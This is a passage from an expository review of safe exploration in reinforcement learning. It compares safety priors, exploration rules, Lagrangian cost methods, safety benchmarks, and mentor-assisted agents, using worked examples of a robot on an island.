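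Those simulations don't show that an agent needs a second learner either. Another objection from the reviews is that ordinary Q-learning with larger punishments might do just as well, which the paper doesn't test. Mahajan and colleagues accept the point and say they don't claim the fear system is necessary. They see it as a plausible way for a brain to implement greater sensitivity to punishment.

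Related designs have shown some promise in machines. Shan, Guidi and colleagues gave simulated agents a Pavlovian learner that associates radio signals at particular places with good or bad outcomes (*Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agents Navigation*, 2026). These agents learned faster than standard ones and spent less time where their position was uncertain. The system also included a planner, so the gains don't all come from the Pavlovian learner.

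Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, train separate reward and punishment learners and use each learner's policy as a prior for the other. They found that an immature prior can become overconfident and suppress learning about alternative actions, much as strong fixed fear does. They therefore mix each prior with a uniform distribution so that no action's probability falls to zero. In grids and simulated robot navigation, their agent was safer and learned more stably than standard deep Q-learning, and it performed competitively on the task. Wang and Uchibe contrast their agent, which still learns from its failures, with safe reinforcement learning, which tries to prevent them.

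## How safety priors compare with standard exploration methods

Most reinforcement learning agents explore without a safety prior. Until an agent has had an accident, the usual exploration rules treat an untried lethal action much like an untried harmless one.

Suppose the island robot is in a cell where it knows one good action, worth 0.5, and has never tried two others. One leads to dry grass and is worth 0, and the other leads into the water and is worth −1. The robot's table still lists both untried actions as 0.

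### What each rule does with an untried action

With ε at 0.1, epsilon-greedy picks the lethal action on a third of its random steps, or 3.3% of visits. Softmax choice (also called Boltzmann exploration) makes better-looking actions more likely:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ)

With a softmax temperature τ of 0.2, the known action has a weight of 12.2 and each untried action a weight of 1, so the robot picks the lethal one on 7.1% of visits. But once an accident has lowered the lethal action's entry to −1, softmax picks it on only 0.05% of visits, whereas epsilon-greedy still picks it on 3.3%.

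An entropy bonus rewards the agent for acting unpredictably. The agent maximises

E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ + αH(π(·|sₜ)))], where H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

For a single decision, the best policy under this objective is the softmax with τ equal to α, so the risk is again 7.1%. Over a longer run, the bonus rewards survival, because a drowned robot stops collecting it. But the robot can't take this into account until it has learned that water ends the episode.

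Optimism under uncertainty picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + βσ(s, a)

where σ measures how uncertain the estimate is. If the robot considers every value between −1 and 1 equally likely for an untried action, σ is 0.58. With β at 2, both untried actions score 1.15 and the known one scores 0.5. The robot tries one of them on its first visit and, if it survives, the other on its second. Thompson sampling is a randomised relative of this rule. It draws one plausible value for each action and takes the action with the highest draw.

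A count bonus is larger for actions or states the agent has seldom tried, for example β/√(N(s, a) + 1), where N is the number of earlier attempts. A curiosity bonus uses a prediction error instead. In random network distillation, one network f has fixed random weights, a second network g learns to imitate it on the states the agent visits, and the bonus is

β ‖g(s′) − f(s′)‖²

The network's error is large in states unlike those seen before. If the error is larger for water than for grass, the robot tries the water first.

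The table shows the robot's chance of taking the lethal action, with and without a prior that flags 90% of dangerous actions. The prior never flags a safe action, and it blocks a flagged action whenever the robot is about to choose it. For the two bonuses, the robot can predict the bonus before it acts, and β is large enough to outweigh the known action's lead.

| Rule | First visit, no prior | First visit, with prior | Ten visits, no prior | Ten visits, with prior |
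|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 3.3% | 0.3% | 29% | 2.9% |
| Softmax or entropy bonus | 7.1% | 0.7% | 52% | 5.2% |
| Thompson sampling | 22% | 2.2% | 93% | 9.3% |
| Optimism or count bonus | 50% | 5% | 100% | 10% |
| Curiosity, water looks strangest | 100% | 10% | 100% | 10% |

With the prior, the risk never exceeds 10%, however often the robot returns, because the prior either blocks this action on every visit or never blocks it. The exploration rule affects how soon the robot finds a danger that the prior has missed. A false alarm can make the robot find it sooner, because if the prior misses the water and wrongly blocks the grass, an optimistic robot is certain to enter the water on its first visit.

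In its original form, the domain prior of Karimpanal and colleagues would not protect an optimistic agent, because it checks only random actions and an optimistic agent takes none. The designer would have to remove flagged actions before the agent compares scores, or subtract a penalty large enough to keep them from scoring highest. A penalty of 1 is enough when β is 2, because it lowers the lethal action's score to 0.15, but when β is 3 the lethal action still scores 0.73, which is higher than the known action's score.

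Designers often add a count or curiosity bonus to the reward when the robot reaches a state, so the robot also learns less from an accident. If a fall has a reward of −1 and the bonus is 1 divided by the square root of the number of visits, the total reward is 0 for the first fall, −0.29 for the second and −0.68 for the tenth.

### Why optimism works when mistakes are cheap

When an optimistic agent tries a new action, it finds a better policy if the action is good, and otherwise reduces its uncertainty and moves on. Random exploration does not target uncertain actions in this way. If a problem requires fifty correct choices in a row between two actions, a random agent needs about a quadrillion attempts on average to solve it.

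Optimistic exploration can cause fewer accidents than epsilon-greedy exploration if the robot can be replaced after each one. On an island with twelve lethal state-action pairs, an optimistic robot that stores its values in a table would fall about once for each pair, while an epsilon-greedy robot keeps falling for as long as ε is above zero. But if the robot can't be replaced, it has no chance to use what it learns from the first fall. A robot that tries ten unknown actions, each with a one-in-ten chance of destroying it, has a 65% chance of being destroyed.

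Optimism has been hard to combine with neural networks, which often give poor estimates of their own uncertainty. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2026) describes DEVOTE, a method that learns the ordinary task value separately from a novelty value, which estimates how much unfamiliar territory the agent can reach after an action. The policy that collects the data maximises the sum of the two. From time to time, DEVOTE also resets the exploration networks part of the way towards random weights, because they otherwise lose the ability to adapt and the agent stops reaching new places. It doesn't reset the task values, so the agent keeps the penalties it has learned.

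In three tests without task reward, DEVOTE matched or beat every other method at reaching new states. The version that relied only on an entropy bonus explored little, and random network distillation helped in two tests but failed in a spiral maze. DEVOTE also earned the most reward in two simulated robot tasks where an obvious strategy led to a dead end.

Diaz-Bone and colleagues measure coverage and reward, but not harm. They sort states into bins, and coverage is the share of bins the agent has visited at least once. On the island, full coverage would include every water cell. They also compute their novelty value from absolute errors, so uncertainty can only attract the agent, but SOOPER also counts uncertainty against an action before the agent takes it.

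### Penalties that adjust to the harm done

Lagrangian methods, the most common way to solve the constrained problem, weigh harm against reward with a multiplier λ that changes during training. They look for the policy that maximises, and the λ ≥ 0 that minimises,

J_r − λ(J_c − d)

where J_r is the expected reward per episode, J_c the expected cost and d the limit. After each batch of episodes, the multiplier moves by a step size η:

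λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

The designer has to choose the cost signal, the limit and the step size, but not the final weight of the penalty. Ray and colleagues consider this an advantage because a designer can't work out in advance which fixed weight will satisfy a given safety requirement. *SafeDojo* (2026), which trains robot-control models in a learned simulator, adds that a fixed weight can leave high-reward behaviour attractive even when it exceeds the cost budget.

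The multiplier only reacts to harm that has already happened. According to *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the standard penalty stays at zero until the average cost exceeds the limit, and can lag further if cost estimates arrive late. Suppose the limit is 25 unsafe steps per episode, an untrained robot averages 60, and λ starts at zero. With η at 0.01 and an update every 30 episodes, λ rises by 0.35 with each update. If the robot starts avoiding hazards only once λ reaches 1, it will take 5,400 unsafe steps over three updates, or 90 episodes, before it does so.

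Once the cost is below the limit, λ falls, the robot takes more risks and the cost can rise again. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reduces this oscillation by treating training as a control system and compensating for disturbances, though so far only in simulation.

A safety prior can take effect from the first step but cannot be set to meet a particular limit, so the two approaches complement each other. Ray and colleagues also suggest that a learned cost function should transfer between tasks better than a learned reward, since a rule against hitting people applies whatever a robot is building. A cost function learned on one task and reused on another is a safety prior.

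### Two benchmarks, seven years apart

In the 2019 Safety Gym results, PPO-Lagrangian's final policies exceeded the cost limit by only 2.6% as much as plain PPO's did, but its total cost over training was still about a quarter of PPO's. The two figures differ partly because the first counts only cost above the limit, while the second also counts the cost that the limit permits. CPO kept 78% of PPO's reward, but its cost during training was 65% of PPO's.

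In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) provide a newer and much faster benchmark of eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. They trained seven safe methods and plain PPO for 500 million steps with ten random seeds each. They called a final policy safe if its average cost per episode was below 25. A method won a task if it earned the most reward while staying safe.

| Method | Wins out of 24 | Safe |
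|---|---|---|
| P3O (penalty for exceeding the limit) | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS (restricted policy updates) | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO (switches between reward and cost) | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 96% |
| PPO with a multiplier set by a feedback controller | 1 | 79% |
| PPO with costs subtracted from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPO with the remaining budget in the state | 1 | 25% |
| Plain PPO | 2 | 12% |

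PPO-Lagrangian is still the safest but gives up a lot of reward. The tradeoff between safety and reward varies, though. In one episode of a navigation task, a CRPO agent drove around most of the hazards and reached 31 goals, while a PPO agent that drove straight through them reached 33.

The ranking also depends on tuning. On a pushing task, changing one general PPO setting raised the rewards of three safe methods from 25–34 to about 81, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. When agents learned from camera images, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks.

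None of the seven methods starts with knowledge of the hazards, so the benchmark doesn't compare them directly with safety priors. However, Tomilin and colleagues found that transferring safe behaviour between tasks helped on some of the hardest ones. They also measured how many runs a reliable comparison needs. The 95% margin of error was about 40% of the average score with three seeds and 22% with five. The Safety Gym averages and the domain prior's test with 12 hazards both used three seeds.

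### An agent that must try everything

Exploring more slowly would delay the robot's first fall. But Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that it would not prevent the fall if the exploration rule has to work in every environment.

An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in any environment a computer could simulate, its expected reward eventually approaches the best it could still achieve from its current position. This standard is lenient enough that an agent stuck in a trap meets it, because the agent can do no better from there.

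Suppose such an agent jumps off a cliff ten times, survives, and never jumps again. Imagine a second environment that is identical except that the eleventh jump leads to maximum reward forever. The agent's experience is the same in both environments, so it behaves the same way and never finds the reward in the second. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal. To be asymptotically optimal, it has to keep trying every course of action for as long as the opportunity recurs.

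If each attempt at some action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, the agent has at most a 37% chance of surviving a hundred attempts and at most about a 0.004% chance of surviving a thousand. With unlimited attempts, destruction is certain unless the agent loses the ability to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because in the real world it would lose many other abilities too.

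The proof assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximum reward forever, because an agent that found such rewards could stop exploring. A similar result holds for agents that only have to be optimal on average over time. These results are consistent with the usual guarantees for optimistic agents, because those guarantees assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent.

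The argument's weak point is its requirement that an agent do well in every computable environment. As a child, one author wondered whether he could fly by jumping from a great enough height, but he never tested it. Prior knowledge makes it reasonable to ignore the environments in which he would have flown.

Cohen and colleagues give an example with a Bayesian agent, which weighs environments by their probability. One action always earns 0.5. The other earns 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the date never comes. At the start, one attempt at the second action is worth making because it raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries the second action at step 100 and earns nothing, the chance that the date is still to come drops to about 1%. Another attempt would, on average, lose more reward than it gains, so the agent stops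 exploring. This is sensible, although it means the agent is no longer asymptotically optimal.

A strict safety prior makes the same choice, but the domain prior does not because it leaves 5% of random steps unchecked. Even with a perfect prior and ε at 0.1, the robot on the four-action shoreline cell steps into the water on 0.125% of visits, giving it a 71% chance of drowning over a thousand visits.

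### Asking someone who knows

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate the difficulty with the Heaven or Hell problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent that knows nothing can only guess which is which. They describe three kinds of assumption that make progress possible: that mistakes are recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge (as with safety priors), or that it can get outside help (as in their own method).

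Cohen and colleagues had already designed an agent, Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor. In the long run it earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and the rate of handovers falls to zero. They tested it in a 10 by 10 grid where about a fifth of the cells held permanent traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed over control on 6.7% of its steps and earned more reward than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor's, but it is not guaranteed to be as safe when it chooses its own actions.

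An agent that relies on a mentor must either get help often enough or be able to generalise from the help it gets. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of its steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

Their proof divides situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section reveals nothing about the others. With a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the sections never come up in a question, and the agent guesses wrong in about half of those. If a wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the agent's chance of getting through all million steps is about 1 in 77,000.

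The positive result also requires that the mentor's policy belong to a class simple enough to learn, and that the extra risk of applying advice from one situation to another grow at most in proportion to the distance between them. The agent follows its own best guess unless the mentor has never shown it that action in a similar situation, in which case it asks. For example, a robot that has seen the mentor go south only inland would ask before stepping south on an unfamiliar shore. As the run gets longer, the share of steps on which the agent asks and its total extra risk compared with the mentor both approach zero.

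The 2024 result covers only avoiding catastrophe. The 2025 paper extends it to earning reward in environments that never reset, and compares the agent's reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start. By this measure, an agent that enters Hell while the mentor enters Heaven has failed, even though it would still count as asymptotically optimal.

The number of questions can still be large, growing roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving constants aside, over a million steps the agent would ask questions on 3% of steps with one dimension, 10% with two and 53% with ten. The method also needs a perfect way to tell when a situation is unfamiliar, which nobody has yet. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions. A safety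 prior could play a similar role by ruling out known dangers, so the agent needs to ask only about the rest.

Cohen and colleagues point out that a mentor who only vetoes dangerous actions interferes less than one who takes over. But a person may fail to recognise a complicated, dangerous course of action when a machine proposes it, even if they would never take it themselves.

### Counting the harm behind the prior

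OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) aims for algorithms that are safe even while learning, like a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. A method that learns its prior from accidents has not met this goal, even if it has no accidents on the new task. Researchers have to count the earlier accidents to compare the method fairly with ordinary exploration.

Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. It covers the agent's behaviour throughout learning, not only that of the finished policy. They acknowledge that it can mislead when one method trains for longer than another. A method that needs source tasks nearly always trains for longer.

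The total number of falls for the same useful work is a better way to compare robots with and without a safety prior than the number of falls per episode. Suppose a robot without a prior falls 100 times while learning a task over 2,000 episodes, and a robot with a domain prior falls 20 times. The prior came from four source tasks, each with 100 falls over 2,000 episodes. Including those tasks, the robot with the prior fell 420 times in 10,000 episodes, or 0.042 times per episode, compared with 0.05 for the robot without one. The prior looks slightly safer per episode, although it led to more than four times as many falls.

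| What the designer needs | Falls without a prior | Falls with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| One new task | 100 | 420 |
| The four source tasks and one new task | 500 | 420 |
| Ten new tasks | 1,000 | 600 |

The prior saves 80 falls on each new task, so if the source tasks have no use of their own, it must be used on five new tasks to make up for the 400 earlier falls. The total should also include any falls needed to build the prior itself, such as those during the repeat visits that the domain prior needs to infer its pseudo-rewards.

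Other priors have different drawbacks. A fall in a simulator wastes only computing time, so it should be counted separately from a fall that destroys a robot. Demonstrations and mentors take people's time and may expose them to danger. The comparison method should also get the same information where it can use it. Thananjeyan and colleagues, for example, gave the same pre-trained critic to every method that had one. Otherwise, the test can't separate the value of the earlier data from the value of storing it as a safety prior.

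Comparisons of accident counts also need a measure of progress, because an agent that hardly moves has few accidents. Among agents that meet the safety limit, Ray and colleagues rank one above another only if it is at least as good on both reward and cost rate, and strictly better on one of them. Even a perfect record may be weak evidence of safety when catastrophes are rare. An agent that completes 2,000 independent episodes without a fall could still have a risk as high as about 0.15% per episode, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would have a 78% chance of at least one fall in the next 1,000 episodes.
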